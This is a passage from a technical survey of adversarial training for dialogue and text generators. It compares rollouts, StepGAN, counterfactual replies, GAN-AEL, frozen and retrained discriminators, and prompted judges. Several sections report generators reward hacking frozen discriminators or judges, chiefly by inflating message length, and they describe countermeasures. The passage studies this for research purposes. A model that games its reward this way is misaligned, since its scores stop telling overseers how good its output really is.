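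The first method uses rollouts, as SeqGAN did. The reward for each prefix (the reply up to and including word $t$) is the average score of five sampled completions. Suppose the completions of "I" average 0.40, because some of them give a name, and those of "I don't" average 0.10. If the usual reward at the start of a reply to this question is also 0.40, "I" gets an advantage of zero. The word "don't" gets 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30, because adding it lowers the average score of the completions.

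Rollouts take a lot of computation. Sampling five completions for each prefix of a 20-word reply produces 100 sequences, whereas plain REINFORCE needs one. A batch of 128 examples took Li and colleagues about a minute on one GPU, which was far too slow for a dataset of millions, so they spread the sampling over eight GPUs.

The second solution trains the discriminator on partial replies, which lets it score every prefix directly without sampling. Training on all the prefixes caused overfitting, because the first word of a reply appears in all its prefixes. Li and colleagues therefore picked one random prefix of the human reply and one of the generated reply for each update. This was much faster than using rollouts, but it made the discriminator less accurate. They found that rollouts gave better results when training time was less of an issue.

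Part of the weakness is that short prefixes contain little evidence, since "I" looks the same whoever wrote it. The two rewards also measure different things, because a rollout reward estimates how good the finished replies that start with a given prefix will be, while a discriminator trained on prefixes learns whether people start replies that way more or less often than the generator does. If people start 10% of their replies to a question with "I" and the generator starts 30% of its replies that way, the ideal score for the prefix "I" is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.30), or 0.25, even if the generator finishes most of those replies well.

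REGS improved slightly on plain REINFORCE. A separately trained classifier misclassified 9.8% of its replies as human, compared with 8.0% for REINFORCE. In one sample comparison, the REINFORCE system answered "tell me how long have you had this falling sickness?" with "i don't know how long it's been", while REGS with rollouts answered "A few months, I guess."

### StepGAN: word scores from an ordinary discriminator

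Tuan and Lee wanted scores for single words without the cost of rollouts. In their system, StepGAN, the discriminator is an encoder-decoder that reads the history and then the reply, and outputs a number $\hat Q_t$ after each word. The score for the whole reply is the average of these numbers:

$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat Q_t.$$

The discriminator learns to separate complete human replies from complete generated ones, as usual, and this training also adjusts the individual numbers in the average. The generator uses $\hat Q_t$, minus a baseline from another network, as the reward for word $t$.

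Let $Q_t$ be the value that unlimited rollouts would give after word $t$. At every position, the average of $Q_t$ over all the replies the generator might draw equals the average final score. Averaging over positions as well therefore gives the same score, and this average has the same form as the formula for $D$. This makes it reasonable to read $\hat Q_t$ as an estimate of $Q_t$, but the two need not agree, because a discriminator could put all the information into the last $\hat Q_t$ and still get the average right.

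Tuan and Lee tracked how much each word's score varied during training to see which words carried the information. For the question "what's your name?", StepGAN's scores varied most at "john" in "i'm john" and "sorry" in "i'm sorry", the words that decide whether the reply is a good answer, and little at "i'm". Scores from rollouts showed a similar pattern, but scores from the discriminator trained on partial replies varied most at the last few positions. These results are encouraging, though they come from four short replies to two questions.

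They also compared the methods on an artificial task with known right answers. Given a row of digits, the model has to pick one and output how many digits come before it, the digit itself, and how many come after it. For 1, 8, 3, the correct answers are 0-1-2, 1-8-1 and 2-3-0. After likelihood training, the model's top answer was right 87.1% of the time. One score per sequence raised this to 88.0%, partial-sequence scoring to 88.3%, rollouts to 88.6% and StepGAN to 90.9%. A version of StepGAN that gives more weight to early words reached 93.0%. Rollouts take more computation than partial-sequence scoring but were only 0.3 percentage points more accurate here.

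Tuan and Lee trained their dialogue models on OpenSubtitles. Five judges rated 200 examples for coherence with the input and ranked the replies by how much information they contained. In the table below, "general replies" are those among the top 10% of replies from the likelihood-trained model, such as "I don't know", unless the human reply was also among them.

| Training | General replies | Coherent replies | Informativeness (0–100) | Grammar errors |
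|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 115,688 | 50.5% | 42.6 | 32 |
| One score per reply | 92,273 | 46.3% | 56.4 | 38 |
| REGS, partial replies | 107,719 | 48.4% | 59.5 | 124 |
| StepGAN, early words weighted | 51,318 | 45.0% | 60.4 | 24 |

StepGAN cut the number of general replies by more than half, but it also had the lowest coherence. "I don't know" is rarely incoherent, so a system that avoids it is more likely to produce an incoherent reply. The table has no row for rollouts because training with them on this dataset required too much computation for Tuan and Lee. They measured only the time for a training step, which was about five times as long with rollouts as with StepGAN, so it is still unclear whether StepGAN works as well as rollouts in conversation.

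The gain in informativeness also depends on how the model chooses its words. The figures above come from taking the most probable word at each step. With beam search, StepGAN's coherence rose to 53.5%, but its informativeness fell to 10.0, close to the 8.9 that the likelihood-trained model scored with the same search.

### Starting from the human reply

Better word scores do not help if the generator rarely produces a good reply. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Training for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) kept the word rewards of REGS or StepGAN but changed how the generator produces replies.

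Their method relies on separating a random draw into a fixed rule and some noise. To draw a word, a program can add a random number to the log-probability of each word in the vocabulary and pick the word with the highest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, the program picks each word with exactly its original probability. All the randomness is in the noise, so a program can store the noise and reuse it with different probabilities.

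For each training example, the method works as follows:

1. Take the human reply and a frozen copy of a likelihood-trained model.
2. Sample noise that would have made this frozen model produce the human reply.
3. Give the same noise to the current generator and let it produce a reply.
4. Score that reply with the discriminator and update the generator by policy gradient.

If the frozen model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.6 after "I'm", "John" 0.3 and "fine" 0.1, and the human said "John", then noise of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4 would explain the choice. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.31, 0.30 and −1.90, and the word with the highest total is chosen. If the current generator's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the same noise gives −0.16, −0.11 and −1.90, so "John" is still chosen, but narrowly. With fresh noise, the generator would choose "John" only 20% of the time. If it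 had preferred "sorry" more strongly, it would have chosen "sorry" even with the original noise. The resulting reply therefore reflects both what the human said and what the generator tends to say. Zhu and colleagues call it counterfactual because it is what the generator would have said in the situation that led to the human reply.

With the same generator and discriminator, counterfactual replies earned a higher average reward than ordinary draws on 10,000 training examples. The update formula doesn't correct for how these replies are drawn, so it gives a biased estimate of the gradient of the generator's average reward. Zhu and colleagues accepted this bias in exchange for more good examples. They still trained the discriminator on ordinary draws.

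They tested the method on DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 everyday conversations. Adding it to REGS raised the number of distinct word pairs, divided by total words, from 0.097 to 0.116, and adding it to StepGAN raised the figure from 0.097 to 0.117. A likelihood-trained model reached 0.045. Overlap with several human reference replies improved as well. Five crowd workers compared replies to 200 histories, and their preferences were less decisive:

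| Comparison | New method preferred | Tie | Other system preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| REGS with counterfactual replies against REGS | 32.3% | 43.8% | 23.9% |
| StepGAN with counterfactual replies against StepGAN | 45.7% | 20.9% | 33.4% |
| StepGAN with counterfactual replies against likelihood training | 66.0% | 15.4% | 18.7% |

The extra step lengthened each pass through the data by about a third, from 912 to 1,215 seconds with REGS. Adversarial training itself added far more time, since the likelihood-trained model took only 84 seconds per pass.

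### Passing the gradient through blended words

All these methods work around the broken link between the discriminator and the generator. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Response Generation via GAN with an Approximate Embedding Layer*, repaired the link instead. A discriminator does not work on words as such. It first looks up an embedding for each word, a vector that represents the word. Their system, GAN-AEL, never draws a word during adversarial training. It takes the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by the generator's probabilities:

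$$\hat e_t = \sum_{j} q_t(j)\, e_j.$$

Here $e_j$ is the embedding of word $j$ and $q_t(j)$ is its probability at position $t$. If the generator gives "doctor" 0.7, "nurse" 0.2 and "doorway" 0.1, the discriminator receives a blend of the three embeddings that is mostly "doctor". A slight change in the probabilities changes the blend slightly, so the gradient can pass from the discriminator back into the generator, as it does with images. The generator also continues its reply from the blend. Adding a little random noise before computing the probabilities encourages variety.

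The discriminator's middle layers turn each reply into a list of features. The generator learns to reduce the distance between the features of its own reply and those of the human reply to the same message, rather than to maximise the discriminator's score. Xu and colleagues made this change to keep the gradient at a reasonable size. They also froze the encoder and the layer that converts the generator's internal state into word probabilities, and trained only the decoder's hidden layers. In preliminary experiments, this made the replies noticeably more grammatical.

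GAN-AEL gets a signal for every position in the reply without rollouts, baselines or the noise of sampled rewards. Xu and colleagues tested it on five million message–reply pairs each from OpenSubtitles and Baidu Tieba, a Chinese discussion site. On OpenSubtitles it scored 0.096 for distinct word pairs, against 0.073 for REGS and 0.014 for likelihood training, and its relevance scores were also slightly higher. Three annotators compared GAN-AEL with REGS on 200 Tieba messages, with ten replies from each system per message. They preferred GAN-AEL in 61% of cases and REGS in 13%, and called the rest ties. Xu and colleagues credit the differentiable link for this result. But GAN-AEL also had a different objective, added noise and frozen layers, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

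During adversarial training, the discriminator receives blends of words instead of the generator's actual word choices. The approximation is good when the generator puts nearly all its probability on one word. If it gives "doctor" and "lawyer" 0.5 each, the blend matches neither, although in use the system would produce one of them and either would be fine. A discriminator may even learn to recognise blends, since human replies never contain them. Matching the features of one particular human reply also treats other good replies to the same message as errors, as likelihood training does. Every step from words to reward must also be differentiable. A check on finished text, such as whether a booking went through, provides no gradient, but policy gradient can use its result directly as a reward.

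## Freezing the discriminator or retraining it

Li and colleagues' 2017 system updates its discriminator five times for every generator update. Training the discriminator once and then freezing it would be simpler and take less compute, because its score would work like any other fixed reward function. This tends to fail, for reasons that an invented example with three possible replies illustrates.

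Suppose people answer a question with reply A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, while the generator gives them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. The ideal discriminator scores each reply $p/(p+q)$, where $p$ is how often people give it and $q$ is how often the generator does. The score is 0.38 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.67 for C, which shows that the generator overuses A and underuses the other two. But if the discriminator stays frozen, the generator maximizes its reward by always giving B. Retraining the discriminator on this new generator lowers B's score to 0.3/1.3, or 0.23, and raises the scores of A and C to 1, so the generator now gets a higher reward for giving A or C.

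Where it ends up depends on the size of the steps. Let one round of training multiply each reply's probability by $e^{\eta D}$, where $D$ is the reply's score and $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one. Like policy gradient, this shifts probability towards high-scoring replies. With $\eta = 1$, the example develops as follows:

| Rounds | Frozen discriminator: A, B, C | Average score | Discriminator retrained every round: A, B, C | Average score |
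|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.52, 0.28, 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.61, 0.22, 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.00, 0.84, 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50 |

With the discriminator frozen, the generator almost exactly matches the human mix of replies after four rounds, but then moves past it because B still scores highest. The average score rises throughout, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. With retraining, the generator approaches the human mix more slowly but settles there, because every reply then scores one half and no change to the mix would raise the average.

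Retraining does not help if the generator changes too much between retrainings. With $\eta = 20$, the generator gives B 84% of the time after one round, A 99% of the time after two, and C 97% of the time after three. Each retrained discriminator correctly marks the most frequent response as overused, but the generator's next update overshoots again. Near the human mix, each round multiplies the remaining error in $\log(q/p)$ by about $1 - \eta/4$, so training converges only if $\eta$ is below 8.

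The example has only three replies, so it leaves out another danger. A real generator can also produce replies that neither people nor its earlier version gave, and a frozen discriminator was not trained to score those. It may give some of them high scores by accident, and reinforcement learning is good at finding such replies.

### A simulated user, with and without retraining

Gul and colleagues tested both choices on UserLM-2.0, their model that plays the human user of an AI assistant. They took an 8-billion-parameter language model, trained it by likelihood on the users' side of real chatbot conversations, and then applied GRPO for 156 steps. In each simulated conversation, the model received a short description of the user's goal and pursued that goal over several turns with an assistant model.

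The discriminator, which has only 395 million parameters, reads the user's messages and the task description and estimates the probability that the user is real. The generator receives a naturalness reward of 1 if that estimate exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. It also receives rewards for raising everything the task calls for and for ending the conversation at the right point. Every 25 steps, Gul and colleagues retrained the discriminator on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. Half of these conversations came from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in training.

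In a second run, Gul and colleagues left the initial discriminator fixed. The generator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. When they read the conversations, they found that the generator had settled on a narrow range of word and turn counts that reliably got past the frozen discriminator.

They also tried two prompted judges in place of the discriminator. One rated the naturalness of a conversation from 1 to 5, and the other saw a simulated and a real conversation for the same task and had to pick out the real one. A final run had no naturalness reward.

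Gul and colleagues used three detectors to compare the finished models: a fresh discriminator for each model, trained on that model's own conversations; a general discriminator trained on conversations from all the models; and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. A conversation passed if at least one of the three gave it a score of 0.5 or more. The last three columns show average scores, on a scale where 100 means certainly human.

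| Naturalness reward | Conversations that pass | Fresh discriminator | General discriminator | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 71.8% | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 |
| Prompted judge, rating | 14.0% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 13.1 |
| Prompted judge, choice between two | 24.5% | 1.0 | 4.9 | 23.1 |
| None | 42.0% | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 |
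| *Starting model, likelihood training only* | 68.2% | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| *Real users* | 100.0% | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 |

Retraining the discriminator clearly beat freezing it on every detector. The fixed discriminator and both prompted judges also did worse than using no naturalness reward. Without a naturalness reward, only the task rewards make the generator drift. A flawed naturalness reward adds further drift towards whatever the flaw favours. In the runs with prompted judges, average message length eventually reached as much as 400 words.

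From each run, Gul and colleagues considered the checkpoints (saved versions of the model) that covered the task well enough, and kept the one whose message lengths and turn counts were closest to those of real users. The fixed discriminator's 11.3% comes from a checkpoint chosen this way, so it is not simply the result of letting a failing run go on too long.

UserLM-2.0 compares less favourably with the model it started from. Adversarial training raised the pass rate by only 3.6 percentage points, from 68.2% to 71.8%. The average score from a fresh discriminator fell from 25.3 to 9.4 and the general discriminator's fell from 50.7 to 36.1, while only Pangram's rose. A discriminator trained specifically to recognise the model could therefore distinguish UserLM-2.0 from real users more easily than it could distinguish the starting model.

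The pass rate hides this decline because a conversation passes if any one of the three detectors does not label it as simulated, even when the other two confidently do. In another run, Gul and colleagues kept the retrained discriminator but removed the rewards for covering the task and for ending on time. This model had a pass rate of 81.2%, higher than UserLM-2.0's, but a fresh-discriminator score of only 2.7. Nearly all of its passes must have come from Pangram, which gave it an average of 78.8.

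The task rewards probably helped pull UserLM-2.0 away from natural conversation, since the run with no naturalness reward had a fresh-discriminator score of just 6.6. But the run without the two task rewards scored even lower. That model properly ended only 30% of its conversations, which may have made it easier to detect, so its score does not prove that the adversarial reward itself leaves recognisable traces. Still, the run shows that a generator can train for 156 steps against a regularly retrained discriminator and remain very far from the equilibrium, where a fresh discriminator would do no better than chance.

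The training did improve how well the simulated user carried out its task. Gul and colleagues call a conversation valid if it passes, avoids basic errors such as copying out the task description, ends properly and covers at least 80% of the task. The share of valid conversations rose from 27.8% for the starting model to 46.2% after training, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. Without a naturalness reward the share was 20.7%, so the retrained discriminator was necessary for the gain. It limited the damage that the other rewards would have done to naturalness. Gul and colleagues describe improving on the starting model's naturalness as an open challenge.

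### Imitating a teacher model

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared frozen and updated discriminators while training a small "student" model to imitate GPT-5-Chat, a commercial model that returns text but not the probabilities behind it. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), treats the student as the generator and uses GPT-5-Chat's replies in place of human ones. Because the goal is to sound like GPT-5-Chat, the experiment can show whether the training loop works but not whether it makes replies more human.

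The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer that produces a single score. For each prompt, the student samples eight replies, and the discriminator learns to score the teacher's reply above each of them. The loss is GLARE's, but compares two candidates at a time instead of several. The student trains with GRPO, using the discriminator's score for each reply as the reward. After a warm-up on the teacher's replies, both networks update on every batch.

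Chi and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the work on GLARE, training one student with a ranking discriminator and another with a two-way classifier. GPT-4o rated the replies, and the 3-billion-parameter student scored 48.9 with ranking and 47.9 with classification, compared with 45.8 before any training. Ranking also scored higher on three other sets of prompts, by 47.9 to 46.4. The advantage is modest and was measured on one student model.

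For the frozen version, Chi and colleagues trained a student on the teacher's replies for one pass through the data. They then trained a discriminator for two passes on that student's output, froze it, and began reinforcement learning. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the reward with replies of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's replies averaged 329 tokens on the test prompts. When they kept updating the discriminator instead, they saw no sign of reward hacking in the whole run.

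Chi and colleagues' length figures suggest that the updated discriminator limited the problem without removing it. On the main test set, replies from the largest student, with 14 billion parameters, averaged 322 tokens before training and 439 afterwards. Ordinary likelihood training on the teacher's replies gave 319, close to the teacher's 329. If the student had learned to match the teacher, its replies would not be a third longer than the teacher's. Chi and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the best GPT-4o score among those with acceptable reply lengths, so the results would not reveal any checkpoints whose replies had grown much longer.

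Length may also have raised the scores, since the instructions to GPT-4o listed level of detail among the qualities to reward. The largest student scored 52.1, compared with 50.6 for likelihood training and 51.7 for the teacher, and closer resemblance to the teacher can't fully explain a score above the teacher's own. In almost all comparisons with the original and likelihood-trained students, human annotators also preferred the GAD student more than half the time and the other model less than 30% of the time.

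A toy experiment by Chi and colleagues qualifies the three-reply example. The teacher was a distribution over ten outcomes with several peaks, and the student could represent only a single peak. Likelihood training spread the student's probability over all the outcomes, while GAD concentrated it on the peaks it could reach. Even an up-to-date discriminator cannot lead a generator to the target mix if the generator cannot represent it.

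In Gul and colleagues' work and in GAD, the generator exploited the frozen discriminator mainly through length. Experiments by Wiliński and colleagues suggest that a frozen discriminator might be safe if it cannot see length, at least if it is a simple one. Once they had hidden length, their frozen version did about as well as the refitted one. But that discriminator had only seven inputs left, which offer little to exploit. Length is harder to hide from a discriminator that reads raw text, because it can pick up length from the text itself.

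### Prompted judges

A prompted judge is also a frozen reward, because nobody retrains it as the generator changes. It might still be harder to exploit than a frozen discriminator, because a large language model is trained on a vast range of human writing, whereas a discriminator is trained only to tell human writing from the output of one particular generator. Experiments so far have given conflicting results on whether the broader training helps.

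In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot to sound less like a machine. At first, they asked leading language models to judge whether each of its sentences came from a human or a machine, and used the verdicts as a reward. The models judged poorly even after some work on the prompt, and the reward kept rising while the chatbot's output became strange. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor judgements to the models' training, which aimed to make them helpful and harmless, not to teach them to recognise how people talk.

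They therefore trained their own judge, a language model that writes out its reasoning before deciding between "human" and "machine". The chatbot receives a reward of 1 when "human" is the more probable verdict. The judge is a discriminator in the sense used here, although the training loop that Zhang and colleagues describe has no step for retraining it. They put most of their effort into its training data. When the judge was trained on replies without any context, it relied on style, and the chatbot learned to write replies that sounded human but did not fit the conversation. They added human dialogues in which a language model had written the last reply, and others in which they had swapped the user's last message with one from a different dialogue. To classify these correctly, the judge had to consider whether the reply made sense.

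*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) measured a similar failure more precisely. It trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to produce the next turn in everyday conversations. The judge, an untrained copy of the same model, rated how close each generated turn was in meaning to the real one and how much of the real turn's information it contained. Each rating ran from 0 to 1, so the maximum reward was 2. The reward rose to about 1.4, and to about 1.8 when the generator could write out reasoning first.

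As a check that did not involve the judge, Gandhi and colleagues measured the average log-probability the generator gave to the real human turns, where higher is better. It was −3.56 before training and fell to −4.4 in the run without written thoughts and −10.2 in the run with them. Likelihood training raised it to −1.72. Two annotators also compared generated turns with the real ones without knowing which was which. They preferred the original model's turn in 36.5% of cases and the likelihood-trained model's in 47.25%, but never preferred a turn from a model trained on the judge's ratings. Those models wrote long, overly accommodating replies full of unnecessary affirmations.

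This result is weaker evidence against prompted judges than it looks, because the judge was very small and rated replies on two criteria other than human-likeness. A reply that repeats every point of the real one, at length and with added courtesies, can satisfy both. Gandhi and colleagues also tried ratings for style and intention, but dropped them because the judge agreed poorly with human raters.

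Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, used a far stronger judge and got better results. Their system, Turing-RL, simulates a specific person in a chat with an assistant or in a Reddit discussion. The judge, with 397 billion parameters, is about a thousand times the size of the UserLM-2.0 discriminator. It reads some of the person's earlier messages, the current conversation and two candidate replies, one real and one generated. It then gives a score $s$ from 1, when the real reply seems far more likely to be the person's own, to 7, when the generated one does. The reward is

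$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

Wang and colleagues capped the reward at 5 to prevent reward hacking. In preliminary experiments, the generator had found replies that the judge scored as much more human than the real ones. With the cap, a score of 7 earns no more than a score of 5, so the generator gains nothing by pushing a reply beyond "slightly more likely to be the real one". They also subtracted a penalty when a reply was much shorter or longer than the real one, which stopped the generator from exploiting reply length, as generators had in the other experiments.

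To test the result, the researchers collected 600 human judgements for each model and setting. In each judgement, a participant read a person's earlier messages and chose which of two replies that person had written. The figures show how often the participant chose the generated reply. The researchers never tested the trained generator against a retrained discriminator.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
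|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similarity to the real reply | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

Turing-RL did significantly better than likelihood training in both settings ($p = 0.044$ for chat and $0.0095$ for Reddit), but on Reddit it did no better than the similarity reward. Wang and colleagues advise treating the human study as support for the broad trend and not as conclusive, especially on Reddit, where participants needed more time for each decision.

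The 57% for chat is a little less successful than it appears, because participants would choose indistinguishable replies only half the time. The margin of error is five points, so participants seem to have picked the generated replies more often than the real ones. The generator may have learned what people expect a human reply to look like and slightly exaggerated it. The reward allows this because it keeps rising above 4, which is a tie, until it reaches the cap of 5.

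Capping the frozen scores does not restore the human mix of replies either. In the three-reply example, a cap of 0.5 would leave A at 0.38 and put both B and C at 0.5. The reward would no longer favour B over C, but the generator would still abandon A, the reply people give most often. A discriminator that scores one generated reply at a time has no information about how often the generator produces it, so it can penalise overuse only if it is trained on the generator's current output.

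The similarity reward results in this study also cast doubt on whether the findings of Gandhi and colleagues generalize. Both studies rewarded resemblance to the real reply, but Gandhi and colleagues' trained models never won a comparison, while Wang and colleagues' won about half. Wang's team trained a larger generator, started it from a likelihood-trained model and told the judge to mark down unsupported content. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

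Turing-RL's results conflict with those Gul and colleagues got from prompted judges. Their judges all used the same 9-billion-parameter model, which answered without reasoning. With the best prompt they found, it identified the real conversation in a pair only 71% of the time, so a generator had plenty of room to earn high rewards without becoming more natural. The experiment also had no reward cap or length penalty. It supports the conclusion that a weak judge without these safeguards does harm, but not their broader advice against using prompted judges to assess naturalness.

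The two studies also measured success differently. Gul and colleagues used trained classifiers, which can pick up statistical regularities that no reader would notice. Wang and colleagues used people, who in most conditions were less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at identifying the real reply. The replies from Turing-RL could well seem real to human readers and still be easy for a newly trained discriminator to recognise. The choice between the two rewards therefore depends partly on the purpose. If the replies only have to seem natural to people, the evidence favours a strong judge with a cap and a length penalty. If the aim is to match the whole distribution of human conversation, only a retrained discriminator measures the right thing, and UserLM-2.0 shows that current training is still far from that aim.

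### Reading the reward curve

The average reward, which people usually watch to track progress in reinforcement learning, is misleading when it comes from a discriminator. In the three-reply example, the average score against the frozen discriminator rises from 0.45 to 0.74 while the generator overshoots the human mix of replies, until it almost never gives the most common human reply. Retraining the discriminator at that point would immediately lower the average to 0.31, even though the generator had not changed.

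When the discriminator is retrained at intervals, the reward curve mixes these two effects. Between retrainings, the reward rises as the generator adapts to the current discriminator, whether its responses are becoming more human or exploiting a new flaw in the discriminator. At each retraining, the reward falls because the discriminator has learned to detect the generator's recent responses. A flat curve can mean that both networks are improving at the same rate or that neither is improving. Even an average reward of exactly one half is ambiguous, because it results from either a perfect generator or a discriminator that has learned nothing.

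Ranking discriminators such as the one in GAD add another difficulty, because the zero point of their scores is arbitrary and can drift during training. This drift alone can raise the average reward over a thousand steps.

Gul and colleagues separated the effects by scoring the conversations from every checkpoint of UserLM-2.0 with every version of its discriminator. Later checkpoints mostly got high scores from earlier discriminators, so the generator had learned to get past them and still could. Earlier checkpoints mostly got low scores from later discriminators, which had trained on conversations of that kind. Both patterns show that the two networks were responding to each other, but they don't show that the generator was getting closer to real users. A generator that kept swapping one trick for another would produce the same patterns, as long as its new tricks also worked on the old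 discriminators.

To measure real progress, one can instead train a new discriminator for each checkpoint, from the same starting point and on the same amount of data, and use it to score conversations it has not seen. If the generator is approaching human conversation, each new discriminator should separate generated from human conversations less accurately than the last, and its average score for generated conversations should rise towards one half. The fall from 25.3 to 9.4 in UserLM-2.0 comes from this kind of comparison between the first model and the last, and a reward curve would not have shown it.

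Training a new discriminator for every checkpoint takes time, so it helps to track a metric that is quicker to compute and doesn't depend on a discriminator. Gul and colleagues compared the distributions of message length and turn count with those of real users. With the retrained discriminator, the gap stayed small and closed again after occasional jumps. With the fixed discriminator and the prompted judges, it kept widening, mostly because the messages grew longer, even as the reward went up. Gandhi and colleagues tracked the log-probability of real replies, which serves the same purpose and requires only human conversations held out from training.

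## Keeping the generator and the discriminator in balance

Retraining keeps the discriminator's score up to date, but the discriminator can get so far ahead of the generator that its score stops being useful. Li and colleagues ran into this problem in 2017 when they trained their generator on the discriminator's reward alone. After a few hours, the generator's perplexity rose sharply as it lost what it had learned in likelihood pretraining. This happened both with one reward per reply and with a reward for every word.

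### How the 2017 training broke down

Li and colleagues explain the breakdown as a chain of events:

1. The generator happens to get worse over a few batches.
2. The discriminator then recognises almost everything the generator writes.
3. Every sampled reply gets a low reward, which marks the reply as bad but gives no hint of what a good one would be.
4. The generator could learn this only by sampling a good reply, and the chance of that is minute because there are so many possible replies.
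5. With no useful reward, the generator cannot recover.

Suppose the generator's replies usually score about 0.2 and, after a few bad batches, all score about 0.01. The baseline network predicts 0.2 until it adjusts, so every sampled reply gets an advantage of about −0.19. The resulting updates cancel out on average but not within a single batch, so they change the generator's parameters more or less at random. Random changes to a pretrained model usually make it worse, which may be why the perplexity kept climbing. Once the baseline has also fallen to 0.01, the advantages are close to zero and the generator hardly learns.

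### Updating the generator on human replies

The remedy is to show the generator the human replies directly. Li and colleagues proposed two versions. In the simpler one, every human reply gets a fixed reward of 1, and the generator updates on it as if it had sampled that reply itself. The update is then

$$1 \cdot \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(y_{\text{human}} \mid x),$$

which is exactly a step of likelihood training.

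In the weighted version, the discriminator scores the human reply, and the generator updates on it only if the score is above the baseline. If the human reply is "I don't know", which the generator already overuses, a good discriminator might score it 0.05. With a baseline of 0.2, the generator skips it. A human reply of "twenty-five" might score 0.91 and get a strong update. The weighted version should therefore encourage dull replies less than plain likelihood training does. Its updates also become stronger when the discriminator easily spots the generator's replies, because the baseline then falls towards zero and the human replies score close to 1.

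A short calculation shows why sampling can't easily replace these updates. de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, point out that likelihood training is itself a policy gradient with a particular reward, $p/q$, where $p$ is the human probability of a reply and $q$ the generator's:

$$\sum_y q(y \mid x)\, \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(y \mid x).$$

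If people give a reply 1% of the time and the generator produces it once in a billion samples, its reward on the left-hand side is ten million, but the generator would need about a billion samples to receive that reward. On the right-hand side, the reply appears in 1% of the human data. The two sides are equal on average, but only the right-hand side is practical when the generator almost never produces the reply.

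### How much of the gain came from the discriminator

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed-reward version made their 2017 system alternate between adversarial and likelihood training. This makes the results harder to interpret. Their results tables don't include a run without the updates on human replies, or one with the same extra likelihood updates but no discriminator reward.

More likelihood training alone would probably not have made the replies less dull, since the likelihood objective was part of the reason they were dull. The same recipe brought no clear gain in preliminary tests on machine translation, so the extra updates do not seem to improve every text generator. The discriminator probably contributed to the gain in dialogue, but the 2017 experiments cannot show how much.

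GAD, the system that Chi and colleagues used to imitate GPT-5-Chat, allows a cleaner comparison because it makes no likelihood updates after its warm-up. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 48.7 before training and 49.2 after three passes of likelihood training on the teacher's replies. It scored 50.8 after one warm-up pass and two adversarial passes. The student still reached 49.7 without its likelihood warm-up. The discriminator's reward therefore seems able to raise the score without likelihood training on the same data, although the two worked better together. GAD's longer replies may again explain some of its lead.

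According to de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, researchers usually limited adversarial training of other text generators to a few passes, often with a small learning rate, so the models stayed close to where likelihood training had left them. These runs may be stable mainly because adversarial training changes the models so little.

### Why a near-perfect discriminator is a poor teacher

The original theory of the adversarial game suggests training the discriminator as well as possible before each generator update. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) examined why this fails for images.

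An image generator turns a short list of random numbers into a much longer list of pixel values, so its images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible images. Real images probably do too. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over a whole region, just as two curves drawn at random on a page usually meet only at isolated points. A perfect discriminator can therefore exist even when the generated images look good. It gives 1 to real images and 0 to generated ones. The generator learns from the slope of this score, but the score is flat around almost all of the images, so it gives the generator no direction for improvement there.

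Arjovsky and Bottou also proved that the problem sets in gradually as the discriminator approaches perfection:

$$\big\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\log(1-D)] \big\rVert < M\, \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The left side is the size of the gradient that reaches the generator. On the right, $\varepsilon$ measures how far the discriminator and its slope are from those of a perfect discriminator, and $M$ is an upper limit on how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, so does the gradient. An experiment tested this by freezing an image generator at three stages of training and training a new discriminator against each version. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, and the generator's gradient fell by orders of magnitude as the discriminator trained.

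The proof applies only where the gradient passes through the discriminator into a continuous output. GAN-AEL is exposed to this problem because its discriminator can learn to recognise blended words. The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) describes a similarly designed character-level system that penalises the size of the discriminator's gradient to make training more stable.

Policy gradient does not use the discriminator's slope, so a flat region does no harm by itself. Generated and human text also overlap more than generated and real images do in the proof, because a typical generator gives every sequence of words a nonzero probability. It could in principle produce any human reply, so no discriminator can separate the two sources perfectly.

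In practice, however, a strong discriminator may still give nearly every sampled reply a score close to zero. If all the scores and the baseline lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$, then

$$\big| D(x,y) - b(x) \big| \le \varepsilon,$$

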